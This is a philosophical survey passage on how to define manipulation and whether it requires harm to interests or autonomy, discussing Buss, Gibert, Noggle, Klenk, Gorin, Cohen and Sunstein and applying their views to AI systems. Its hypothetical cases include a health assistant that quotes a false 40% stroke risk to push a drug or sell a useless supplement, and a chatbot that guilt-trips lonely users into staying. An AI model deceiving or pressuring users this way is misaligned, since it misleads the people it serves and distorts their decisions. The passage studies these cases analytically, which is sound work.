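Nagging is harder for defenders of this view to explain. A parent who buys a nagging child a phone to get some peace has a real reason to buy it and may have weighed that reason correctly. One answer is that nagging damages self-control, and with it autonomy. Michael Cholbi suggests that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Similarly, Robert Noggle has recently argued that manipulative pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. This covers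 a parent who gives in while still thinking the phone is a bad idea.

The view doesn't cover a parent who calmly decides that quiet is worth giving a teenager a phone. But perhaps that isn't manipulation. The teenager has changed the parent's options, since the parent can now have a quiet evening only by giving them the phone, and that is closer to mild coercion by Raz's distinction.

| Account | What manipulation damages | Open guilt trip | Open nagging |
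|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | Independence in forming goals and reaching decisions | Probably manipulation | Unclear |
| Susser and colleagues | Awareness of the influence | At most a failed attempt | Not manipulation |
| Hanna | Quality of deliberation | Manipulation if the guilt is excessive | Only if the target deliberates worse |
| Renzo | Response to reasons | Manipulation if the guilt is excessive | Only if the target gives in for a bad reason |

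These differences matter for software too. A developer who looked only for hidden influence would miss a chatbot that openly pleads with a lonely user not to log off.

### Buss's argument that manipulated people still choose

In an influential 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate or deceive has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument roughly as follows.

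1. A manipulator leaves the target able to choose, and typically relies on the target to do so.
2. Influence that leaves people able to choose does not undermine their autonomy.
3. So manipulation does not undermine autonomy.
4. Nor would an autonomous person rationally reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless and some is valuable.
5. So the value of autonomy does little to explain why we should not manipulate each other.

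Buss's main example for the fourth step is romantic love. People falling in love often behave in ways one could fairly call manipulative, such as hiding how keen they are or waiting a day before answering a message. Buss thinks love may even require some of this, and few people would want to do without it.

The second step is the weakest. A person who hands a wallet to an armed robber also makes a choice, and probably a sensible one, but nobody would say the robber left the victim's autonomy intact. Defenders of the autonomy condition can say that autonomy involves more than the ability to choose. The encyclopedia entry suggests that false beliefs reduce people's ability to achieve ends they have chosen autonomously. The man in (c) wants to avoid a stroke and can reason well, but the false story leads him to spend his money on something that won't help.

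That reply works less well for (b), where the man also wants to avoid a stroke and the false story makes him more likely to succeed. One can say he lost autonomy only if one holds, as Renzo does, that how he made the decision matters even when he gets what he wanted. Renzo agrees with Buss that manipulated people keep their capacity to respond to reasons, and says that the manipulator exploits exactly this capacity.

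A common reply to the romance example is that the forms of manipulation an autonomous person would consent to are not wrongful. This keeps the link between autonomy and wrongness, but it doesn't show that manipulation must undermine autonomy. If playing hard to get is manipulation and leaves autonomy intact, then manipulation doesn't require damage to autonomy, whether or not anyone does wrong. Defenders could say that welcome games of this kind aren't manipulation, but it seems more plausible that they do take away a little control, which people are happy to give up.

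Other writers have reached conclusions close to Buss's. In *El valor de la manipulación en las relaciones de confianza* (The value of manipulation in relationships of trust), Cázares-Blanco (2025) argues that manipulation is morally neutral in itself, and that its target may even encourage it, more or less consciously, in search of experiences that satisfy vital interests. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen denies that all manipulation involves disrespect for autonomy.

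In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) make a similar objection against Susser and colleagues. They say that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that Susser and colleagues assume otherwise by treating autonomy as the absence of manipulation. Klenk and Hancock argue that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy is a question for empirical research.

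Part of this disagreement is about scale. If a website tricks a woman into one bad purchase, she may still govern the rest of her life well, but the autonomy condition requires only that she lose control over that purchase. The demand for evidence is still awkward for anyone who makes loss of autonomy part of the definition, because they would have to show that a website had reduced its users' control before they could call it manipulative.

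### Manipulation that increases autonomy

Manipulation can increase a person's autonomy. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that later gives her a wider choice of careers and makes her better at examining her own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more difficult case. A woman has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Suppose he succeeds by making her feel that she would be betraying everyone who helped her leave, although he knows that none of them would see it that way.

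The friend seems to have supported her autonomous choice, and few people would say he acted wrongly on balance. But it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help her, which suggests that what he did was still pro tanto wrong. This is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only when and because it undermines autonomy. If he did nothing wrong in any respect, he would have had no reason to prefer an honest conversation that would have worked just as well.

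A better answer is to look at her autonomy over two periods. On the evening she nearly went back, she decided on the basis of guilt she had no reason to feel, so she had less control over that decision. This makes the manipulation pro tanto wrong. Over the following years she has far more control over her life than she would have had with her partner, which explains why the manipulation was justified on balance. This answer also lets us keep the autonomy condition as a definition of manipulation, because the friend did undermine her autonomy that evening, even though he increased it in the end.

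Some people will find this answer too permissive because it allows us to take autonomy from people now in order to give them more later. They will say that the friend should have left the decision to her. The answer also depends on predictions. The friend can be fairly confident that she will be freer away from an abusive partner. A developer whose tutoring system manipulated students into studying could also claim that education would make them freer, but would have much weaker grounds for believing this about each student.

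On Frankfurt's account of autonomy, the woman may not lose autonomy even in the short term. She wants to stay away from her partner, and she doesn't want her longing to decide the matter. After the friend's intervention, she acts on the desire she identifies with. If she has lost no autonomy, the autonomy condition implies that the friend didn't manipulate her.

Renzo can explain what she lost, because she stayed away for the wrong reason. Renzo also denies that good intentions change the nature of the act. A manipulator who helps people reach their own goals still imposes an end on them, namely that they reach those goals. Susser and colleagues likewise say that manipulating people towards ends they have chosen for themselves is harmful. The answer therefore works better for those who locate the damage in how a person makes a particular decision than for those who ask whether the result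 fits the person's deeper values.

### Gibert's view that the wrong is always some other wrong

Sophie Gibert rejects the idea that manipulation is wrong because it damages someone's reasoning. In a 2023 paper she argues for what she calls the Reductive View, that the wrong of manipulation is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights", specifically rights against interference.

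*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) describes the cases Gibert relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap by comparison and he will pay more for them. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly because he is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take risks and play badly. A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. In each case the influencer makes someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong, even pro tanto. She concludes that worse reasoning can't be what makes wrongful manipulation wrong.

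Gibert explains wrongful cases by looking for a different right. For example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled.

Parmer replies that Gibert's harmless cases are special. The police can lock up a hostage taker without owing him an apology, but it is still normally wrong to lock people up. He has forfeited a right that other people keep, and he may have forfeited a right against manipulation in the same way. Similarly, boxers may punch each other because the conventions of the sport suspend a rule that otherwise applies. Parmer adds that many people object to manipulation in business and in court, so Gibert can't assume these cases are innocent.

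Gibert answers the point about conventions by noting that negotiators may flatter each other, but it would be wrong for one to bring up a shameful secret so that the other is too embarrassed to negotiate well. She argues that if negotiators gave up a right against having their reasoning made worse, both would be acceptable. Parmer responds that the embarrassed negotiator can complain about the invasion of his privacy, just as someone who invites a guest in can still complain if the guest breaks down the door.

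Parmer's reply is convincing for boxing and basketball, where the players know the conventions and have agreed to play. It is less convincing for the shop, where the customer may not know that the order of the displays affects what he pays, so it is hard to say that he has given anything up. Parmer may have to say that the saleswoman wrongs him slightly, which many customers would probably accept.

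The case of Molly and Tom is a problem for Gibert. As Parmer points out, she relies on a right not to be misled while denying that there is a right not to be manipulated, and she has no general theory of which rights people have. Without one, she could invent a new right for each awkward case. She also has to explain why people so often complain about being manipulated if the manipulation itself never wrongs them.

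Renzo's account directly conflicts with Gibert's view, which Renzo has criticised in a separate paper. For Renzo, manipulation is "a special form of using someone as a means", because it makes a person's own reasoning serve the manipulator's ends. This would explain how the customer could have a complaint even though nobody lied to him or invaded his privacy. The saleswoman used his ability to compare prices to get him to pay more. But the basketball player uses her opponent's judgement in much the same way, so Renzo seems to need something like Parmer's conventions to explain why that is acceptable.

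Gibert's view is about why manipulation is wrong, so one could accept it and still define manipulation as influence that undermines autonomy. The definition would then be less useful to a developer, who would do better to check whether an assistant misleads its users or invades their privacy than whether it manipulates them. Gibert says that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. But someone still has to explain why people have rights against interference. If the reason is that people are entitled to control their own decisions, Gibert's explanation also depends on the value of autonomy.

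## The view that neither kind of harm is required

Manipulative influence sometimes fails. Suppose the assistant tells the man in version (b) that his stroke risk is 40%, but he doubts it and asks his doctor, who tells him that the true figure is 10%. He then calmly considers whether to take the drug. He has lost nothing and has decided well, so the assistant has harmed neither his interests nor his autonomy. Most people would still call its scare story manipulative. If they are right, manipulation depends on what the influencer does, and harm is a common result but not a requirement.

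Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues for this view with the example of a car seller who appeals to a buyer's pride to sell a more expensive model. If the buyer sees through the tactic, Susser and colleagues have to say that no manipulation took place, because on their account manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. Klenk objects that whether the seller manipulated the buyer then depends on how alert the buyer was. He adds that the account suggests buyers who could have noticed the tactic are partly to blame for the manipulation, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating sellers.

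Anyone who treats manipulation as a success term, as Barnhill does, can reply that the seller only attempted it. However, "she was being manipulative, but he didn't fall for it" makes sense, because the adjective describes what the influencer did, while the verb usually describes an effect on the target. Klenk draws a similar distinction and defines only manipulative action, leaving open what it is to be manipulated.

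Failed attempts therefore show that an influencer can act manipulatively without harming anyone, but not that a person can be manipulated without being harmed. A defender of the autonomy condition can also describe the failed scare story as an attempt to undermine the man's autonomy, which keeps harm in the definition as the thing attempted. Removing harm from the definition altogether requires cases in which the influence works, the target reasons well, and nobody is trying to make the target reason badly.

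### Noggle's attempt to lead someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. Noggle pictures these as three psychological levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their decision. A person's strongest desire should be for whatever they believe they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

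Two of Noggle's examples involve no lies. In a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They gave him a desire to move without giving him any reason to. In the other, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn. She already knows which restaurant he prefers, and by sulking he is trying to make his preference count for more than it should.

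Since Noggle's definition concerns the attempt, it also covers Satan tempting the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread. Noggle compares manipulation to lying. People who say what they believe to be false are lying even if nobody believes them, or even if what they say turns out to be true.

On this account, the same technique can be manipulation in one case and not in another. Someone who vividly describes starving children, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is trying to move the listener towards an ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". Similarly, a developer would not be manipulating users by having the health assistant describe a stroke vividly so that they take a 10% risk as seriously as they should. It would be manipulation to tell them the risk is 40%.

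### Whose ideals count

Noggle measures the target's state against the influencer's ideals for the target, after also considering objective ideals and the target's own ideals. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, so objective ideals may be impossible to find. Using the influencer's ideals also preserves the parallel with lying and lets people tell when they are manipulating someone, which they need to know to avoid doing it.

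The drawback of Noggle's definition is that it implies sincere people never manipulate. Noggle accepts this, and says a racist who stirs up racial fears he thinks justified is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. Werner's case of a racist school principal makes this harder to accept. The principal speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group because he wants her to be afraid and to remember what he regards as her place. He may even want to stop her thinking clearly, since he believes she ought to obey without thinking. Under Noggle's definition he is not manipulating her, because he is moving her towards what he considers ideal for her.

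Werner argues that the validity of such beliefs has to matter in Noggle's account, and that the account needs a requirement that influencers identify with their targets in some way. This requirement would probably exclude the opinions of the principal and of Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. But it would also make the definition harder to apply, because the principal may be quite sure that he understands the student.

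Jason Hanna's objective standard handles both men more easily, but it can count well-meaning people as manipulators. Suppose a doctor misreads a study and believes that a harmless mole is dangerous. She describes skin cancer vividly to make her patient as frightened as she thinks he should be. She meets Hanna's definition because she has intentionally used a non-rational means that makes his deliberation worse, even though she was trying to help him see his situation accurately.

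### Klenk's careless influence

Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons for it to that person. The influencer may still care about the result. For example, a parent may care a great deal that a child has good reason to wear a coat, but still use whatever method gets the coat on.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Noggle's manipulator resembles a liar, who needs some view of the truth to depart from it, whereas Klenk's manipulator needs no view about what is ideal for the target. Egon and the principal therefore both count as manipulators if they just use whatever works.

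The account also allows for manipulation without a conscious plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan is plausibly manipulating them into feeling guilty without consciously intending to. Noggle's 1996 definition has trouble accounting for this case because it requires an intention to lead people astray.

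The main objection is that Klenk's account counts too much as manipulation. It covers much of ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children, and Klenk allows that it may cover coercion too. Klenk replies that manipulation in this sense is often permissible. But some of the results are odd even if calling something manipulation doesn't criticize it. In one of Klenk's cases, a politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because that is what they want to hear. Klenk thinks she manipulates them. Yet the voters can examine her arguments, which are sound, and many people would just call her insincere. If she has manipulated them, the most likely explanation is that they now have a false belief about what she will do in office, and defenders of the autonomy condition can give the same explanation.

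Klenk's second paper adds the requirement that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons to the target. In that paper, failing either requirement is enough for manipulation. Read literally, this makes the doctor who sincerely misread the study a manipulator again.

### Gorin's counterexamples

In the draft paper *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin looks for cases of manipulation without harm, loss of autonomy, or any bypassing or subversion of reason.

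Mildred has dementia and an infection, and refuses to go to hospital. She sometimes mistakes her son for her dead husband, whose advice she would follow, so her son waits until she makes this mistake and then asks her to go. Gorin says that the son manipulates her but neither intends harm nor is likely to cause any. This is a strong case against requiring actual or expected harm to interests.

**Autonomy.** A cafeteria manager puts the most profitable dishes at the front of the line because people tend to choose what they come to first. Gorin thinks the manager manipulates at least some customers without undermining anyone's autonomy. But a customer who picks a dish because of its position is not choosing for a reason they have examined. Defenders of the autonomy condition can say that the customer loses a little control, or that the influence is too slight to count as manipulation.

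Gorin's other case is more difficult for them. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, shows him the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques reflects for some time, is convinced, and kills himself. Gorin argues that Jacques acted autonomously but that James manipulated him. What James did is appalling, but it is less clear that he manipulated Jacques. He presumably hid his motive, and Jacques might have been more suspicious of the arguments if he had known it. If James had admitted from the start that he wanted the money, and Jacques had still found the arguments convincing, it would be harder to say that James manipulated him.

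A medical researcher truthfully tells dying patients that a new drug extends life twice as long as their current drug but has serious side effects. He leaves out that this means two months instead of one. His tactic works only if the patients reason about what he tells them, so he hasn't bypassed their reason, but he has led them to reason badly by omitting a fact they needed.

Gorin therefore adds a case in which the target seems to reason well. Someone who plans to tell the target an enormous lie in two months prepares by giving the target sensible advice and sound arguments, so that the target will believe the lie. Gorin says that this preparation is already manipulation, although the target ends up with the attitudes that a rational and fully informed person would have. The target's beliefs about the advice do fit that description, but the target's trust doesn't, since nobody who knew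 about the planned lie would trust the person planning it.

From these cases Gorin concludes that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. People trying to persuade honestly will normally stop if they notice that their argument is unsound, even if the listener is already convinced, but a manipulator who only wants the result has no reason to stop. This failure can take several forms. The company selling useless supplements wants people to do something they have no good reason to do. The liar who gives sound advice wants people to accept what they have good reason to accept, but cares about those reasons only as a means of winning trust. Mildred's son cares about her reasons for going to hospital, but he chooses his method only because it works.

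Gorin can therefore explain why manipulation and harm often go together, much as Sunstein does. But Gorin may ask too much of people who try to influence others. Klenk points out that a marketer can put up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the aims of everyone who walks past. It would be strange to call the poster manipulative because the marketer mainly wants sales.

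### Definitions for AI systems

Some definitions written for AI also leave out the target's welfare. Kenton and colleagues (2021) require that the person's response benefit the AI system and result from a flawed process. The process may bypass the person's deliberation, involve a faulty mental state or attach a penalty to refusing. These flaws correspond to the three main families of philosophical accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure.

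Under this definition, version (b) is manipulation if a reward in training counts as a benefit to the assistant, even though the man is better off. But requiring a benefit to the system may leave out some cases. A chatbot might use guilt trips because it learned them from human writing, even if they never earned it any reward. Its users would feel the same guilt and make the same bad decisions as users of a chatbot that benefited from guilt trips.

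A simpler approach is to count all intentional influence as manipulation. Researchers then don't need to decide which mental states are faulty or who benefits. But this definition also counts good teaching as manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues' example of maths exercises suggested. Suppose a student thinks that a half plus a third is two fifths. A maths tutoring system asks her whether two fifths of a cake is more or less than half. She sees that it is less, so adding a third to a half can't give two fifths. The tutor chose the question to change her belief, and she may not have known why it asked. Under this definition, the tutor has manipulated her, and it could have avoided doing so only by not trying to teach her.

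If this counts as harmless manipulation, a developer who wants to prevent manipulation would need another term for the influence worth preventing.

Noggle can explain the difference by saying that the tutor moves the student's belief towards the truth. Klenk can say that the tutor chose the question because it helps the student see why her answer is wrong. But suppose the developer rewarded the tutor only for raising test scores, and the tutor would have used a memory trick if that had raised them more. On Klenk's and Gorin's accounts, this tutor may be manipulating the student even when it asks the same question.

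| Definition | Exaggerated danger, useful drug (b) | True figures, given only because they work | Good maths question, chosen only to raise scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle, 1996 | Yes, if the influencer knows that the figure is false | No | No |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gorin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if reward is a benefit | No | No |
| All intentional influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

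If two students answered the same question and learned the same thing from it, it is hard to believe that only one of them was manipulated. Klenk and Gorin identify a real risk, because a tutor that aims only to raise scores may later use a misleading shortcut. That risk is a reason to distrust the tutor, but it doesn't show that the lesson was manipulation.

### Systems whose states are unclear

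Accounts based on the influencer's state of mind are hard to apply even to people. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. Noggle says that to know whether this was manipulation, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that it is better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame or punishment, but this is little help to a regulator.

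It may be unclear whether software has any intentions. The encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones make people buy more or stay longer. It could easily end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. But it has no opinion about what its users should believe or feel, so it can't intend to lead them astray in Noggle's sense.

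Klenk's account is easier to apply because we can ask what the influencer would have done in other circumstances. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which reminds its users to be mindful. We can ask whether its designers would have sent the reminders even if these had revealed no reason to be mindful. They probably would have if they only wanted people to use the app more.

Developers could run this kind of comparison on an AI system. They could give copies of the health assistant different evidence about which risk figures persuade users, while keeping the medical evidence the same. If the figures it quotes change with the evidence about persuasion, it is choosing them for their effect. The comparison wouldn't show whether the assistant has intentions, and it would cover only the situations the developers thought to test.

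Klenk also doubts that most AI systems could aim to reveal reasons, arguing that they can't understand causes, let alone reasons. This argument is much less convincing now that language models can explain in detail the reasons for and against a treatment. Being able to give reasons is still different from choosing words because they reveal reasons. But if no machine could choose words that way, Klenk's definition would make every tutoring system manipulative, which is the same problem that the all-influence definition has.

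### Whether a mistake is a kind of harm

Noggle's 1996 definition works better for trickery than for nagging or peer pressure, which can succeed without giving the target a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle responds in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against their own better judgement. If so, trickery and pressure both get people to make mistakes. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) develops this idea into what is now called the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad.

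Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure always works through akrasia, since a parent may calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. He also doubts that the badness of making a mistake explains why people often experience manipulation as a violation, since people often make mistakes on their own without feeling violated.

The Mistake Account does not require harm to interests, because Noggle's mistakes include faulty beliefs and emotions, which can lead to good choices. If a mistake meant a choice that is bad for the person who makes it, the account would be a version of the interest condition. The man in (b) is right to take the drug, but he mistakenly believes that his risk is 40%. Noggle can therefore call (b) manipulation without saying that the man is worse off.

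Harm to autonomy is harder to exclude as a condition. People who form false beliefs, feel unsuitable fears or choose against their better judgement are no longer guided by reasons they can examine. The Mistake Account and the autonomy condition will therefore usually give the same result when manipulation succeeds. They can differ over small mistakes, since on some theories of autonomy a person with one false belief still governs the choice they base on it. They differ more clearly over failed attempts, if Noggle keeps the earlier view that trying is enough. In Klenk's and Gorin's cases, the target makes no mistake. These cases would completely separate manipulation from loss of autonomy, but they are also the ones where it is least clear that anyone has been manipulated.

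## Whether calling something manipulation should already condemn it

Klenk and Gorin can count harmless and even helpful influence as manipulation because they don't treat the word as a criticism. Many people do, so they will resist some of the examples. Saying that a maths tutor manipulated a student sounds like an accusation, but it is hard to see what the tutor did wrong. Part of the disagreement about harm is therefore about whether calling something manipulation already condemns it.

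Under a moralized definition, calling something manipulation already condemns it. The simplest such definition would be "wrongful influence", much as murder is wrongful homicide. We can apply a descriptive definition without first deciding whether the act is wrong. The psychologist David Buss and his colleagues, for example, use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence when they study how people affect each other's behaviour.

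A middle option is to define manipulation by a feature that is usually bad, such as deception, and leave open whether a particular act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes such definitions from "fully" moralized ones, which few philosophers accept. Hanna's definition takes the middle option, since making someone's deliberation worse counts against an act without settling whether the act was wrong. The interest and autonomy conditions work the same way, so people who accept either can explain why "manipulation" sounds bad and still say that some manipulation is justified.

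### Wood's argument for descriptive terms

In 2014 the philosopher Allen Wood argued for using words such as "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation" in a non-moralized sense. He thinks a moral argument should identify facts that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of something, and that these words are more useful if they refer to such facts. Fleur Jongepier and Klenk illustrate this with social media. If someone asks what is wrong with it, "it can be manipulative" seems an informative answer. But if "manipulative" meant "influencing people wrongly", the answer would be close to "social media is wrong because it is wrong".

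Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, had already treated a related word this way. For Wood, exploiting people means using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and this definition leaves open whether doing so is wrong. Wood explains why we usually object to exploitation by adding the moral belief that exploiting people is shameful and being exploited is degrading. Anyone who disagrees about a case can then say whether they dispute the facts or the belief.

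This argument is strong against defining manipulation as wrongful influence but weak against the middle option. If manipulation is influence that makes people reason worse, someone who calls social media manipulative is still saying what is wrong with it.

Fully moralized definitions also have trouble with the interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If he was right to do it, his influence wasn't wrongful, so under such a definition he didn't manipulate anyone. But if he had known there was no bomb and had played on the prisoner's fears in the same way out of boredom, that would have been wrong, and so it would have been manipulation. It is odd that whether he manipulated the prisoner should depend on whether there was a bomb, when he said the same things in both cases.

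One can avoid this problem by saying that manipulation is, by definition, only pro tanto wrong. To refute this weaker claim, we need an example of manipulation that isn't wrong in any respect. Wood describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security staff remove him. We might well applaud the politician, but perhaps only because he chose the lesser evil. Playwrights who play on an audience's emotions are a better example, since it is hard to object to what they do. However, many people would say that a good play moves its audience without manipulating them.

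Marcia Baron treats manipulation as prima facie wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but may turn out not to be wrong at all. Where the presumption holds, she treats manipulation as only pro tanto wrong, so other considerations can still outweigh its wrongness.

| Definition of manipulation | Did the interrogator manipulate the terrorist? | What one has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful influence | No, if he was right to do it | Whether the influence was wrong |
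| Influence that makes people reason worse | Yes, if the fear distorted the prisoner's reasoning | How the influence affected reasoning |
| Any intentional influence | Yes | Whether he meant to influence the prisoner |

### What ordinary speakers mean

The main argument against a neutral definition is that, according to the encyclopedia entry, we typically call an influence manipulation partly to criticize it. A neutral definition may suit some scientific purposes, but it leaves out that criticism.

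Examples of neutral or approving use don't fully answer this argument. Pilots manipulate controls and orthopaedists manipulate fractures, but Cohen (2025) explains in *An Elusive Concept* that this is a separate sense of the word, which comes from the Latin for "hand". The psychological sense isn't recorded in English until 1828. Patricia Greenspan notes that popular books often commend manipulation as a skill in managing people. But we can admire how well someone does something without approving of it, as people sometimes do with a clever forgery.

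Still, the blame may not be part of the word's meaning. People who say a colleague was late are usually complaining, but "late" only means after the agreed time. A colleague who stopped to help at a road accident was late and did nothing wrong. "Manipulation" could work the same way if it named something people normally have reason to complain about.

Surveys could help decide between these explanations, but Jongepier and Klenk point out that most philosophical work on manipulation tests definitions against invented cases. Verdicts about these cases may reflect only the intuitions of philosophers from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

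A useful survey would keep the tactic the same and change only whether it was justified. Half the participants could read about an interrogator frightening a terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and the other half about an interrogator using the same words on a witness to a minor theft. If far fewer people in the first group called it manipulation, that would suggest the word expresses a moral judgement. If both groups called it manipulation equally often, but the first group was much more likely to think it acceptable, a descriptive reading would fit better. To test the interest condition, researchers could describe an assistant frightening a man into taking a drug, and tell only some participants that the drug is useless.

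Jongepier and Klenk doubt how much one can infer from such answers, especially if manipulation turns out to be a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. That seems unlikely, since people use the word in everyday conversation. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation, said he had never met anyone who didn't immediately know what sort of thing he meant.

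A more serious limit is that a survey can show only what people mean by "manipulation". Knowing this is useful to a company announcing that its model manipulated some users, because the public may take the announcement as an admission of wrongdoing. But the company can't learn from a survey whether the model did anything wrong, or which kinds of influence to prevent.

### Cohen's cluster of features

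Cohen suspects that definitions of manipulation fail because no feature is common to all cases. Neither the process of influence nor its outcome determines whether something is manipulation. A teacher may give beginners a partly false explanation because they need it to understand the true one later. This is misleading, but we wouldn't normally call it manipulation. Cohen thinks that presenting a valid proof, however, can be manipulation if the speaker expects that the listener won't follow it and will be too embarrassed to admit this. A good outcome doesn't rule out manipulation either. A person who has behaved badly ought to feel guilty, but a friend can still manipulate them into feeling it by rubbing it in.

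Cohen therefore treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that several criteria count towards it but none is necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the more typical a case of manipulation it is. There are ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
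- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for their own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little one would expect such influence in the situation

Cohen thinks a metaphor unites the items on the list. When we see an influence as manipulation, we see the influencer as operating a person like a machine.

This list includes harm to autonomy as bypassing or subverting rational control, and harm to interests can fall under the effect on the target. Both count towards manipulation, but neither is required. In version (c), the assistant uses a frightening story to sell a useless supplement, which meets most of the criteria. In (b), the assistant tells the same story to get a man to take a useful drug. This meets fewer of them, since the drug helps him and nobody profits at his expense. On Cohen's account, (b) is a less typical case of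 manipulation, which fits the hesitation many people feel about it better than a plain yes or no.

Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so, and that it has a central role as a "lubricant" of social frictions. Cohen's everyday examples are mostly mild. A father whose daughter won't change out of her pyjamas tells her that dressing faster than him would show that she is truly grown up. He is now late for work, so he sends a colleague a slightly more dramatic excuse than the real one, in case the colleague feels slighted.

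Cohen supports this in two steps. The first is to argue that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case of manipulation, so manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen 2025) similarly rejects the claim that manipulators necessarily show disrespect for their targets. But the first step shows only that no single feature makes all manipulation wrong. Every case could still be wrong for one reason or another, just as every act prohibited by a criminal code could be.

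The second step is that manipulation is so useful in a good human life that it is implausible to call it bad at all. But something can be indispensable and still be bad in some way. Dentists sometimes have to hurt people, but it would still be better to avoid the pain if they could. Likewise, the parent might prefer that his daughter get dressed when he explains that they are late.

Cohen's conclusion also depends on how broadly one defines manipulation. If cheering up a nervous guest is manipulation, then some manipulation is plainly fine, but a critic can deny that it is manipulation. Cohen's own examples show how uncertain the boundary is. He lists choosing clothes to impress potential collaborators among the manipulations of an ordinary morning. A few pages later, he says that dressing up for a job interview would not normally be manipulative. A cluster concept allows for such borderline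 cases, but a court deciding whether a company broke the law needs a clearer boundary.

### Sunstein's proposed right

Sunstein also rejects moralized definitions. In his book *Manipulation*, he contrasts "manipulation" with "generous" and "cruel", which he thinks nobody can define without praise or blame. He says that manipulating a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health might be a good thing to do. But he defines manipulation as failing to sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, and he adds that this definition contains something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. This makes his definition a version of the middle option.

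He also doubts that any single definition will cover everything. He thinks defining manipulation is more like interpretation, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it, than like counting how most people use the word. Interpretation in this sense means looking for an account that fits existing practice and makes the best sense of it.

Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, argues for a moral right not to be manipulated but says a legal right is harder to create. A vague law would leave people guessing what it prohibits, and an overbroad one might cover flirting and most advertising. Sunstein would therefore begin with the worst practices, so that lawmakers need to define only those. His examples are hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

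In Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that hiding a contract term is simply fraud. Sunstein answered that it is almost fraud, but that it is only manipulation if the term is in the contract and merely hard to find. He thinks people who unknowingly agreed to pay every month should be able to get out of the arrangement. He compares the proposal to the right to privacy, a fairly new idea around 1900 that lawyers then specified bit by bit.

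The legal right would initially cover much less than Sunstein's definition. It would apply where people lose money or time without clearly understanding that this is happening, so it requires both a loss to their interests and a gap in their understanding. It would not cover a guilt trip over the holidays. Nor would it cover version (b), because the man gains from the drug. Lawmakers would still have to judge which practices are bad enough to prohibit, but they would do so in advance. A court could then decide whether a company had hidden a term without also deciding how wrong that was.

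### Labels in AI research

Researchers who test AI systems face a similar choice when they label what a system does. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use "harmful manipulation" and "manipulation" interchangeably. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm, so it can't be harmless. This usage is consistent but easy to misunderstand. Someone who reads that a model engaged in harmful manipulation will probably assume that its users ended up worse off, but (b) would qualify even though the man benefits.

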